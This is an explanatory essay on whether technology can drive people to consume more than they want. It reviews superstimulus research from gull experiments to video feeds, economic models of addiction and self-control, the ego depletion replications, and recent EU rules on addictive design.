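# Superstimuli and Engineered Addiction: Can Technology Push People into Consuming More Than They Want?

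## What a superstimulus is, and what is in dispute

A superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus, is an artificial or exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus the response evolved for. The usual example is a candy bar. Human appetites for sugar, salt and fat evolved among people who had to work for all three, and a candy bar combines them in a way that no natural food did. *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes it as more concentrated in all three than anything in the ancestral environment, which is slightly too strong, since honey is sweeter and bone marrow fattier.

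Hedonic overconsumption means consuming more of something pleasant or compelling than one thinks best on reflection. For example, someone means to eat one candy bar, finishes the bag, and wishes the next day that he had stopped. The standard is the person's own considered view, which may differ from a doctor's or a parent's.

A feed of short videos fits these definitions less neatly. It is easy to picture overconsumption, such as a viewer who means to watch for ten minutes, is still watching an hour later, and would rather have slept. It is harder to say which natural stimulus the feed exaggerates. Faces, gossip, jokes, danger and novelty are all candidates, but there is no known natural level of gossip, for example, to compare the feed with.

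### From plaster eggs to products

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen coined the term "supernormal stimulus" after finding, for example, that some birds preferred giant plaster eggs to their own. In *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), the Harvard psychologist Deirdre Barrett applied the idea to people. Her summary of the book lists examples including French fries, sugary drinks, huge-eyed stuffed animals, television, pornography and diatribes about menacing enemies. Animals encounter supernormal stimuli mostly when experimenters build them, while people build their own. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts* (2010), an animal that escapes from the laboratory returns to natural stimuli, but people cannot so easily escape surroundings they have made themselves.

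Barrett's list calls for caution because an idea that covers French fries, teddy bears and the wars of the last century explains each rather loosely. Comparing a nation going to war to a fish attacking a red dummy is also an analogy. Daniel Akst, who reviewed the book for the Wall Street Journal, complained instead that Barrett did not weigh the costs of these stimuli against their often large benefits.

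Barrett thought people could resist superstimuli. Humans, she wrote, are the one animal that can notice the plaster egg "and climb off". She also held that pleasure follows habit, so a person used to tart berries enjoys them as much as someone else enjoys cake. She still wanted regulation, especially where public health was at risk. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had taken a gloomier view three years before her book. He argued that companies compete to make their products ever more tempting, while human willpower does not grow to match.

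Other writers on AI have changed the word's meaning. *The age of superstimuli* (2018), a blog post, applies it to any sensory input with a large effect on thought or behaviour, "usually" because the input amplifies something people evolved to respond to. Contributors to LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write, add the condition that a superstimulus must also damage survival, reproduction or some other high-level goal. Under that definition, calling a product a superstimulus assumes that it is bad for people, which is most of what the two sides disagree about. Tinbergen's sense of the word is safer because it leaves harm out.

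### Habit, self-control and two kinds of addiction

The term "addiction" causes similar trouble. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief by three economists, divides it into two measurable parts, habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using a product more today increases use tomorrow, and using it less today reduces it. For example, after a month of opening a news app at breakfast, a person reaches for it again the next morning. A self-control problem is a gap between the use a person plans or endorses in advance and their actual use, as when someone resolves to put the phone away at eleven but keeps using it until half past twelve.

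Habit formation and self-control problems can each occur alone. Practising the piano forms a habit that most players are glad to have, and Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that habit formation may reflect learning, or an investment that pays off later. The two do harm in combination, because an extra half hour on the phone tonight strengthens the urge to use it tomorrow. This combination is called economic addiction, which researchers infer from behaviour without diagnosing anyone. A person who wants to use an app for twenty minutes a day but keeps slipping back to forty would qualify.

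Clinical addiction is a diagnosed disorder marked by lost control and continued use despite serious harm. A gambler who keeps betting after losing their home is a classic example. The main American diagnostic manual lists gambling disorder but not social media addiction, so headlines about millions of "addicted" users usually describe something milder than clinical addiction.

People can also feel pulled towards a reward (wanting) without getting pleasure from it (liking). For example, someone may go on refreshing a feed that stopped being fun half an hour ago. The definition of hedonic overconsumption therefore covers things that are compelling even if they give no pleasure.

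A commitment device is a limit that a person sets now on their later choices, such as a daily cap, set in the morning, that blocks an app that night. Researchers like these devices because people who pay for one show that they expect to break their own plans. Not paying is weaker evidence that a person has no self-control problem, because someone who does not see the problem will not pay to fix it. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems.

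Engagement optimisation is companies' practice of choosing content and design by what raises clicks, time spent or return visits. A company might show two versions of a home screen to two random groups of users (an A/B test) and keep whichever version holds people longer. Nobody involved needs to intend overuse, or even to know why one version held people longer.

### The usual design features

Much of the argument about design concerns five features, including infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. Infinite scroll loads more posts as the user nears the bottom of the page, so the page never ends and has no gap that might prompt the user to stop. Autoplay starts the next video by itself, so the user keeps watching unless they decide to stop. Notifications are messages that an app sends to the phone, often to bring back someone who has left. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation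 of AI companion apps, found an extreme case in Linky, which sends its users dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive.

Unpredictable rewards are payoffs that come at irregular intervals, as on a slot machine. Loot boxes in video games, which players buy without knowing what is inside, work on the same principle. Opening an app to see whether anyone has replied is a milder example. Personalised ranking uses a person's past behaviour to predict which post or video will hold their attention, and puts it first.

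The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) includes four of the five features but does not list unpredictable rewards separately. According to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026), the Commission reasoned that a constant supply of new content could push people into "autopilot mode". The findings are still preliminary, and TikTok called them "categorically false".

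### Addictive or merely engaging

Companies presumably keep these features because they raise use, but anything that makes a product better also raises use. Allcott and colleagues distinguish addictive features, which raise use but which users would choose in advance to be without, from merely engaging ones, which raise use that users endorse.

Suppose a video app introduces subtitles and autoplay, and each adds ten minutes to average daily use. A viewer choosing settings for the coming week keeps the subtitles and turns autoplay off. For that viewer, autoplay is addictive and the subtitles are engaging, although the company's usage figures for the two are identical. Another viewer, who plays music videos while cooking, keeps both. Whether a feature is addictive therefore depends on both the feature and the group of users, and can't be determined from time spent.

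Regulators instead judge a design by its purpose or foreseeable effect. In *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, is concerned about design meant to keep people scrolling rather than give them the best possible service. The European Commission proposed a consumer law, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on 11 November. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, services would have to let users switch off any feature that the company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and another recent one, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

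The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, objects to the whole category in its statement on the proposal. It argues that the Commission confuses addiction with attention, that no clinical evidence ties these features to addiction, and that a test of "compulsive" or "excessive" use would raise the same question about books and television. The clinical point is fair but limited, because economic addiction does not depend on a diagnosis. The point about books is stronger, because "excessive" means little until someone specifies whose standard applies.

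What people choose in advance offers one way to tell the two kinds of feature apart, since few readers would ask for a duller novel. But this test gives more weight to what people want when they plan their week than to what they want once they are on the sofa, and people sometimes make stricter plans than they would endorse on reflection. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on how to make the distinction.

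### The four claims

People who worry about superstimuli, and people who dismiss the worry, often argue about different propositions. There are at least four, in rising order of strength:

1. Technology can make stimuli that draw a stronger response than anything natural.
2. Such products lead many people to consume more than they themselves think best.
3. Deliberate design features, and not only appealing content, cause a material part of the excess.
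4. Better technology will bring most people to give up what they value for consumption.

Claim 1 is only about the strength of a response. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer has suggested that music is a superstimulus for a mind drawn to speech. If he is right, claim 1 holds for music, yet hardly anyone complains of listening to too much of it. Claim 2 needs evidence about what people think is best, which measures of response strength don't provide.

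Overconsumption can also have causes other than design. A student may stay on an app longer than she likes because her friends are all there and leaving would cut her off, a trap that Allcott and colleagues discuss alongside addiction. People may also watch more than they want because the videos are good. To support claim 3, a researcher has to change a feature, hold the content steady, and find that unwanted use falls. A fall in total use is not enough, because removing a useful feature such as subtitles would also reduce total use. Personalised ranking is harder to test this way because it changes which content people see. When a feed keeps people watching by finding videos they love, critics and the company can reasonably disagree about whether to attribute the viewing to the design or to the appeal of the content.

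Claim 4 is a forecast that most people will lose what they value, which is much more than losing part of an evening. The first three claims could all be true even if the average excess stayed at forty minutes a day and people bought better timers to limit their use. As Allcott and colleagues note, people can use a product more than they would like and still get substantial value from it. Claim 4 also requires that products keep becoming more compelling without reaching a ceiling, and that people who now keep control start to lose it, before either habits or laws adapt.

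### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments on animals and on brain stimulation give the clearest support for claim 1, because the experimenter can offer an artificial reward alongside a natural one and see which the animal chooses. These experiments don't test claim 2, because a gull has no considered view about how long to sit on an egg. Laboratory studies of people eating processed food, playing gambling machines or watching personalised video come closer to testing it. Their main weakness is that a short, supervised stay in a laboratory, with the food or the stakes supplied, is not much like ordinary life.

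Field experiments that pay or help people to use their phones less test claim 2 most directly, because they can compare what people do with what they planned. However, they usually treat an app as a whole, so they cannot identify which part is responsible. Experiments that change a single feature test claim 3 directly, but time spent is easier to record than regret, and time alone does not distinguish an addictive feature from an engaging one. Company records can show what designers intended and what their own tests found, but the public mostly sees the documents that lawyers chose to present in court. A jury's verdict decides liability but does not measure the size of an effect.

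The evidence for claim 4 is thinner. The argument from market incentives gives a reason to expect a trend but does not measure one. Usage records can cover whole populations, and so can natural experiments, in which an outage, a ban or a staggered launch changes access for only some people. But other things tend to change at the same time as access, and usage records don't show whether users are glad of the time they spent. Surveys and diagnoses count the people who lose control and those who later recover, but the counts depend on the wording of the questions and the cut-off for a disorder. Studies of AI companions and AI-generated feeds examine the technology closest to the one in the forecast. However, this research is the newest, the heaviest users chose their own level of use, and the products may change before a long study can finish.

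## The argument that markets will outbuild human restraint, and the replies

The forecast in claim 4, that better technology will bring most people to give up what they value for consumption, rests mainly on an argument about markets. Yudkowsky made it in 2007 in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*. He began with online gamers, at least three of whom had died after playing for days without rest, and asked how a product could become so absorbing that after 57 hours a person would choose another hour of it over food or sleep. His answer has four steps:

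1. Human tastes evolved as guides to what was beneficial, and in ancestral conditions they were mostly good guides.
2. Manufacturers can now supply what a taste responds to without the benefit, and in stronger doses than any ancestor met.
3. Competition rewards the product that tempts slightly more than its rivals, even after it has begun to harm the people who buy it.
4. Human restraint is limited and evolved to deal with weaker temptations.

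If all four hold, temptation keeps growing but people's ability to resist it does not. Yudkowsky did not conclude that governments should step in. He expected regulators to pursue failures dramatic enough to make the news and neglect products that do milder harm. He also wondered whether falling birth rates were an example of growing temptation, with the market supplying ever more tempting alternatives to children "while the attractiveness of changing diapers remains constant over time". But diapers have improved a good deal, and the argument overlooks that technology can also make the things people value easier and more pleasant.

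The account of evolved tastes is well supported for food but fits games and video feeds less well. Yudkowsky guessed that games hold players through challenges that are neither easy nor impossible, rewards at irregular intervals, rising scores and the company of other players. A stronger cue also does not always draw a stronger response. For example, most people would find a soft drink with three times the usual sugar less appealing.

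The step about competition is more open to dispute. Yudkowsky supposed, for illustration, that a game 5% more addictive than a competitor's might take half of the competitor's customers. He recognized that a subscriber who loses his job stops paying, so companies should want players who enjoy themselves and keep working, but he answered that no company can hold back while its rivals press on. One reader replied that games might become more addictive but also safer, with forced breaks, since companies lose business when their customers die. Another reader thought this confused the industry's interests with those of a single company. If the leading game kills a tenth of its players every year, a rival who can win the whole market with a more entertaining game that kills 15% still gets rich. The death rates are absurd, but the reasoning about who bears the losses is sound. It also supports a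 third reader's proposal to make each company legally liable for the deaths its own game causes.

The competitive pressure to make a product more tempting also depends on how the company earns money. A game with a flat monthly fee, such as World of Warcraft in 2007, earns the same from someone who plays ten hours a month as from someone who plays two hundred, while a service that sells advertising earns more the longer people use it. The argument therefore fits today's free, ad-funded feeds better than it fitted World of Warcraft, Yudkowsky's example.

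### Does willpower run down?

Yudkowsky relied on a theory then popular in psychology for the step about restraint. He wrote that resisting temptation draws on "an exhaustible supply of mental energy", and that a superstimulus probably drains it much faster than an ancestral temptation would.

Psychologists call this draining of self-control "ego depletion". *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) describes the usual experiment. One group does a task that demands self-control, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. A comparison group does an easy version, in which the word and ink match. Both groups then do a second task that needs self-control, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse.

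Researchers express the result as d, the gap between the two groups' average scores measured in standard deviations. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) write that their meta-analysis of published experiments gave a d of 0.62, a medium effect. They add that another team found signs of bias from small studies and a corrected figure close to zero. A replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants then found a d of 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15). According to the magazine *Discover*, the laboratories had modelled their procedure on an experiment that reported a d of 0.69.

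Kathleen Vohs, who had helped develop the theory, led a larger test with 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021). The main analysis gave a d of 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The data were four times more likely if depletion had no effect than if it had an effect of about 0.30, the size the researchers had specified beforehand. When they included the participants their rules had excluded, d rose to 0.08 and became significant, but an effect that small would do little to support Yudkowsky's argument. *A multilab replication of the ego depletion effect*, which tested 1,775 people in 12 laboratories, also found a small effect, 0.10.

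A newer result is more favourable to ego depletion. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) suspected that earlier tasks had been too easy or too short to tire anyone. They gave 2,078 people in 14 samples a demanding eye-movement task for 30 to 40 minutes, then tested how well they could hold back a response. They found effect sizes of 0.31 to 0.35, with almost no variation between samples.

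Roy Baumeister, who originated the theory, sees this as vindication. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, he argues that most of the failed replications did not deplete their participants' willpower, and that ego depletion may be the best-replicated finding in social psychology. A review, *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), had already called its replicability well established. Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, accepts the new result but thinks it shows ordinary mental tiredness. He argues that tired people can still make an effort but are less willing to. He still considers most of the thousand or so studies that used a few minutes of exertion worthless.

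The two men disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Baumeister now says depleted people are conserving energy rather than running out of it, because they do well again when offered a good enough incentive. Neither man defends the idea that a few minutes of resistance can use up a person's willpower. This counts against the step as Yudkowsky wrote it, since walking past a candy bar takes seconds. A weaker version could still be true, in which a person who has worked hard all day is more likely to spend the evening on a feed.

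But the argument depends only on restraint failing to strengthen as products become more tempting, whether or not willpower gets used up. These experiments didn't test that. They measured how people perform on laboratory tasks after earlier effort, and none compared a strong temptation with a weak one. Yudkowsky's evolutionary explanation for why willpower is limited is a guess. He suggests that ancestors with too much of it probably starved themselves to please the gods.

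Restraint also comes from customs and laws. One reader of the essay offered the precedent of distilled liquor, which brought several generations of serious abuse to new places before people partly adapted. Another pointed out that software changes much faster than drugs do. If adaptation takes generations and the product changes every month, the precedent is not very comforting. *The age of superstimuli* similarly argues that new technology will make both self-control and regulation easier to get around, and that banning addictive algorithms will be "nigh-impossible". But a culture that has learnt to be wary of feeds in general does not have to relearn this for each version, so comparing the speeds probably overstates the problem.

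### Choosing the setting in advance

The economist Robin Hanson, on whose blog the essay appeared, thought it overlooked an easy solution. People who find candy bars too tempting can take jobs in places without candy machines, and people who cannot pass an ice-cream stand can shop elsewhere. They then need willpower only once, at a calm moment, instead of every time they face the temptation. He wrote that economists had modelled many such situations and repeatedly concluded that giving people ways to control themselves is enough, unless they underestimate how weak their self-control will be.

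In a follow-up post, *Bias on Self-Control Bias*, he argued that paternalism does not help people who know about their self-control problems and can commit themselves in advance. He quoted a 2004 paper on the contracts companies offer in gambling, credit cards, health clubs and other trades, which concluded that inconsistent preferences over time reduce consumers' welfare only if they are naive about those preferences. A 2002 paper by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin similarly found that, in realistic settings, self-control problems are a plausible source of severely harmful addiction only when people are partly unaware of them.

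Hanson's reply therefore depends on people being aware of their weakness and able to commit. He asked why telling people that they underestimate their weakness wouldn't fix the problem. He also suspected that some people overestimate their weakness, and years later he cited a theoretical paper from 2011 in support. It found that people who fail to learn how much self-control they have end up underestimating it. This is easy to believe of very cautious people, since someone who never keeps biscuits in the house never finds out whether he could resist them.

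People may also err in the other direction. Voorhoeve (2012), in *Tax Unhealthy Behaviour or Improve Self-Knowledge and Self-Control?*, describes three biases that Rabin identified. Present bias is the tendency to choose what is attractive now against one's long-term interest, and naivety is the failure to foresee this. Projection bias is the tendency to judge future wants by present ones, as when someone who has just eaten a large dinner plans a very small breakfast. As the previous section noted, Allcott and colleagues found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems with phones. So Hanson's own exception seems to apply to some extent, at least for digital products.

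The ability to commit varies more from product to product. There are many workplaces, and it is easy to choose one without a candy machine. But as another reader objected, supermarkets put candy beside the checkout line, where nobody can avoid it. Someone else replied that a competing supermarket could, in theory, hide its candy and win the customers who mind, though few supermarkets do. A feed is even harder to avoid because it is on the same phone as messages from work and family. In the discussion under his post, Hanson seems to have accepted that a market can supply too few means of commitment even when nobody underestimates the problem, and that regulation could then increase the supply. The remaining dispute is much narrower than the one about whether to ban temptation. A rule that makes companies offer an off switch, as the proposed Digital Fairness Act would, is closer to Hanson's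 position than to a ban.

Another reader, who finds certain games far more addictive than most people do, replied that he had never bought World of Warcraft because he strongly suspected he would become addicted. If enough potential addicts behave like him, games that are too addictive will lose sales. This is a good answer for products that people must decide to buy and already know by reputation. It works less well for products that are free, recommended by friends, and more compelling after people join. Even people who successfully avoid games can end up wasting the time in another way. One reader kept a computer so slow that games were not worth loading, and spent the time complaining about games on forums.

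### Addiction as a consistent plan

Some economists would question whether heavy consumption is a mistake in the first place. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, set out to show that even strong addictions can result from a consistent, forward-looking plan. In their model a person's satisfaction at any moment depends on ordinary goods, on the addictive good, and on a stock S built up by past use of that good. If c is current use and δ is the rate at which the effects of past use wear off, the stock changes according to

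dS/dt = c − δS

This leaves out money the person spends on changing the stock directly. For a harmful good, a larger stock reduces satisfaction or earnings. The person knows this and treats the future harm as part of the price, so a cigarette costs what the shop charges plus the value of the damage to come.

Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for anyone in whom it forms a habit. In the simplest version this happens when

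(σ + 2δ) × a > b

where σ is the person's impatience, a is how much a larger stock raises the appeal of one more unit, and b is how quickly the harm from each addition to the stock grows. Suppose that a is 1, b is 0.7 and δ is 0.2. For a patient person, with σ at 0.1, the left side is 0.5 and the good is not addictive. For an impatient one, with σ at 0.5, it is 0.9 and the good is. The same product can therefore be addictive for one person and harmless to another, and the definition also covers jogging, music and religion.

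The theory predicts that moderate use is unstable when past use strongly increases the desire for more. Below some level of past use, people drift towards abstaining, and above it they move towards heavy use. That fits cigarettes and cocaine, which have many abstainers, many heavy users and fewer people in between. The theory also explains why people end strong addictions by stopping abruptly, since light use is unstable too, and why a divorce or a lost job can start an addiction that outlasts the distress. It also predicts that users will respond more to a lasting price rise than to a temporary one.

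Becker and Murphy's model of rational addiction does not explain why someone would pay to be stopped from consuming something. The addict in the model is following the best plan available, given his preferences and circumstances, so a lock on the cigarette cupboard could only get in his way. In the terms of the previous section, the model describes habit formation without a self-control problem. The philosopher Jon Elster made a similar objection, that real addicts are ambivalent and want more control over themselves. Becker and Murphy also concede that their notion of rationality is weak, since it allows a person to discount the future almost entirely.

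Evidence that people look ahead does not settle whether they need help consuming less. In *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, Gruber and Köszegi studied increases in American cigarette taxes that states had enacted but that had not yet taken effect. Monthly consumption data showed that smokers took the coming rise into account, as Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction predicts. But smokers also misjudge how hard it will be to quit, and they look for devices to help them. Gruber and Köszegi therefore altered the model so that a smoker's present and future preferences conflict, and found that it still predicted the forward-looking behaviour. They estimated that the best tax was at least one dollar a pack higher under the altered model than under rational addiction, because smokers harm their own future selves.

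### When more viewing means less benefit

Platforms face the same difficulty when they try to learn from usage data what people want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been right. Like the host, the platform in their model wants people to be happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

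The model gives each user two selves. After every item in the feed, such as a video, the impulsive self reacts first. If the item appealed to it, the user goes on to the next item without thinking. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and in doing so allows for what the impulsive self will do. Four numbers govern the outcome:

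- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

A session then has two phases. In the first the user is glad to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W on balance. In the second the reflective self has had enough but the user keeps watching on impulse, for p/(1 − p) further items on average. Each of these brings nothing and costs W. So, on average,

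items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

and if the net value is negative, the user does not open the app.

Now let v be 2 and W be 1, and start with a feed where q is 0.9 and p is 0.5. The user wants ten videos and watches eleven, for a net value of 9. The company then ranks the feed to maximize time spent. The result depends on which kind of video the ranking promotes.

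| Feed | Items wanted | Items watched on impulse | Total watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| Ranked for time, finds videos that are harder to stop (p rises to 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Ranked for time, finds videos that stay interesting for longer (q rises to about 0.944) | 18 | 1 | 19 | 17 |

Viewing rises from 11 items to 19 in both cases. In one, the user loses almost all the benefit of the app, and in the other, the benefit nearly doubles. A company that looks only at session length cannot tell which case has occurred.

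If the company keeps making videos harder to stop and p reaches 0.92, the net value falls below zero and the user quits. The company's data would show viewing climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among a platform's heaviest users.

If greater moreishness comes with better content, ranking for time can help a user up to a point before it harms him. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the average value of an item rises from 2 to 2.5, the user now watches 14 items and the net value rises from 9 to 11. But if both keep rising at the same rate until p is 0.9, he watches 19 items and the net value falls to about 7.7.

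In the model, people who stay away from products they cannot control, like the reader who never bought World of Warcraft, do limit what a company can do to its users. However, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only moreishness, the feed that maximises viewing leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. The company can't make the user worse off than he would be without the app, because he would quit, but it can take away everything he gained from it. A better rival service could help users, because it would raise W and they would leave sooner. For people who foresee their own behaviour, then, competition works against Yudkowsky's conclusion. Someone who overestimates his restraint could keep opening an app that makes him worse off, though Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users don't make this mistake.

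A site can also keep people longer without any compulsion by giving them less per item, which reduces the benefit to them. For example, a long series of instructional videos increases viewing time when one short video would have been enough.

To learn whether its feed is more interesting or just harder to stop using, a company can ask people how long they meant to stay. In the table, the user of the harder-to-stop feed would report nine unwanted items out of 19, and the user of the more interesting feed would report only one. The company can also check whether satisfaction falls in the longest sessions, or whether fewer people visit as sessions lengthen. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against minimising unwanted use alone, because it is also zero when a person never opens the app.

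Their model proves that the problem is possible but doesn't show that it is common. It leaves out habit formation, so a long session tonight has no effect on tomorrow's use, whereas Allcott and colleagues measured habit and temptation together. It also counts only the reflective self's view, so it gives no weight to any pleasure the impulsive self takes in the last nine videos. Someone who thinks idle scrolling is a good way to spend an evening will reject that assumption and much of the conclusion with it.

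Some evidence from actual rankings favours personalisation. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings produced substantial gains for consumers compared with a single bestseller list, although the gains were uneven. But estimates of consumer surplus ordinarily infer people's benefit from what they choose, and Kleinberg and colleagues question that inference. The inference is safer for a purchase that someone thinks over than for the next video in a feed.

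*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) proposes a recommender that favours items with lasting value, which it calls enrichment, over tempting ones. Users might choose between this system and an ordinary one when they join. The paper predicts that they would always choose the enriching one, because it assumes that the reflective self makes the choice. A side benefit is that creators would have less reason to make tempting content if the ranking stopped rewarding it. It is less clear why a company that depends on advertising would offer the choice.

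### Would people choose pleasure alone?

A different kind of reply holds that people want more from life than pleasure, and so will turn down even a perfect superstimulus. Its defenders usually cite a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience they liked while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. Inside, they would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them, and because they want to be a certain kind of person, which he thought was impossible for someone floating in a tank.

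Most people do refuse when researchers ask roughly this question. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), the philosopher Dan Weijers reported that 84% of his participants refused. However, they may have had reasons other than a love of reality. Some people worry that the machine will break down, and others may simply prefer the life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias.

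Felipe De Brigard tested the second possibility in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, by mistake, and could either stay connected or return to reality. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay, compared with 50% when the real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco and 87% when it was that of a prisoner in a maximum-security prison.

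Only 16% of Weijers's participants would enter the machine, while about half of De Brigard's would stay in it. If people cared only about reality, these shares should be the same. The gap suggests that roughly a third of people would keep whichever life they already have. This estimate is crude, because the samples and wordings differed, and because leaving the machine also meant giving up every friend and relative the person had known. Status quo bias also does not explain why more than half of the participants who knew nothing about their real lives chose to leave the only life they remembered.

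Weijers tried to remove the bias entirely. He described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, had nearly all his best experiences in the machine, and now had to choose one permanently. Participants were asked to ignore the effects on other people and say what would be best for the stranger. 55% chose the machine and 45% chose reality. People may be readier to recommend comfort to a stranger than to accept it themselves, so this is an imperfect measure of what they want for their own lives. Together, the surveys suggest that many people value contact with reality for its own sake, though far from the near-unanimity that the original question suggests, and that very few value it enough to choose a prison cell.

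The form of the offer matters too. In *Nozick's Experience Machine* (2018), Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of participants would accept the machine but 53% would accept a pill that gave them similar experiences. A pill seems less drastic than a tank, and a short video seems less drastic still. The user of a feed decides only whether to watch another video, not whether to exchange his life for a better-feeling one. He can choose another video hundreds of times a week without ever considering whether he would accept the total.

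## Experiments on animals and on brain stimulation

The study of superstimuli began with herring gulls. An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip, and a newly hatched chick pecks at the spot until the parent brings up food. Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck (1950) held model heads in front of chicks, changed the features one at a time, and counted the pecks. A long, narrow bill drew more pecks than an ordinary one. The most effective model was a thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, and it looked almost nothing like a gull.

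Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test this result statistically. Nearly sixty years later, in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, Ross-Smith (2009) tested the rod on chicks of a closely related species. She compared it with a flat card model of an adult's head in profile and included other models in each test.

| Other models in the test | Pecks at the rod in 30 seconds | Pecks at the head in 30 seconds | Statistically significant? |
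|---|---|---|---|
| A head seen from below | 21.7 | 17.1 | Yes |
| Heads with one of the rod's four features | 20.9 | 10.4 | Yes |
| Heads with three of the rod's four features | 22.0 | 20.1 | No |

Pecks at the rod hardly changed between the second test and the third, while pecks at the ordinary head doubled. Ross-Smith suspected that the very attractive models in the third test had made the chicks peck more overall. So the advantage of a superstimulus may depend partly on what else the animal has just seen.

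The white stripes mattered most, followed by the red colour, while length and thinness added little. Exaggeration had a limit. Chicks pecked 13 times at a rod 1 mm thick, nearly 19 times at rods of 3 to 4.5 mm, and fewer than 16 times at one of 12 mm.

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod worked because it resembled the parent's bill seen from below. But Ross-Smith's model of that view did no better than a model of the ordinary profile. She found some evidence that the rod resembles food, since worms and small fish can also be long, reddish and striped. Earlier researchers had noticed that chicks called out to model heads but stayed fairly quiet while they pecked at rods. If she is right, biologists spent decades comparing this famous superstimulus with a bill when it actually exaggerates a worm or small fish. People also disagree about what a video feed exaggerates.

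### What Tinbergen's records showed

Tinbergen is equally well known for an experiment on the red spot, using model heads with patches of different colours. According to Machteld, a former doctoral student of the biologist Carel ten Cate, Tinbergen left his data sheets and models in Leiden when he moved to Oxford. Ten Cate compared the sheets with Tinbergen's later accounts and found large discrepancies. In the original data, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen blamed his own mistake of showing the red-patched model more often than the others. He later adjusted the figures, and eventually described a balanced experiment he had never done.

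Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, repeated Tinbergen's experiment in two ways, using replicas of his original models. When they showed the red-patched model more often than the others, as Tinbergen had, it again failed to draw the most pecks from chicks, but it did draw the most when they showed every model equally often. They also confirmed his explanation that chicks lose interest in the red-patched model disproportionately when they see too much of it.

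Tinbergen's correction was therefore about right, but he should not have presented it as data. The science blog Acronym Required (2009) pointed out that the Nobel committee had praised his experiments as "comprehensive, careful and quite often ingenious". Textbooks still give the tidy version. Macmillan's *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment* states that chicks need the red dot before they will peck, which is hard to reconcile with the results for the black patch.

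Ten Cate's replication concerns the natural red spot, so it does not directly support the result for the striped rod. Ross-Smith's tests are better evidence for that result. The chicks also got bored, so a stimulus they prefer when it is new may not keep its lead after many showings.

### Eggs and bottles

Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, based his experiments on gulls' habit of rolling stray eggs back into the nest. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he decorated about two hundred fake eggs and took them to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. Ruwet's *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)* (1999) reports that Baerends and Rudolf Drent offered gulls pairs of dummy eggs over twelve breeding seasons and recorded their choices.

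Gulls were more likely to retrieve larger eggs, across a range from half to twice the normal length, although the biggest frightened some birds. They also preferred green eggs to brown ones, even though real eggs are mostly brown, and preferred dense, dark speckling. According to the university's account, colour and dots mattered little, which conflicts with these choice tests. The gulls clearly preferred a densely speckled green dummy, 50% larger than a normal egg, to real eggs. This is better evidence for claim 1 than the rod is, because the gulls could have chosen a real egg, whereas the rod was tested only against cardboard.

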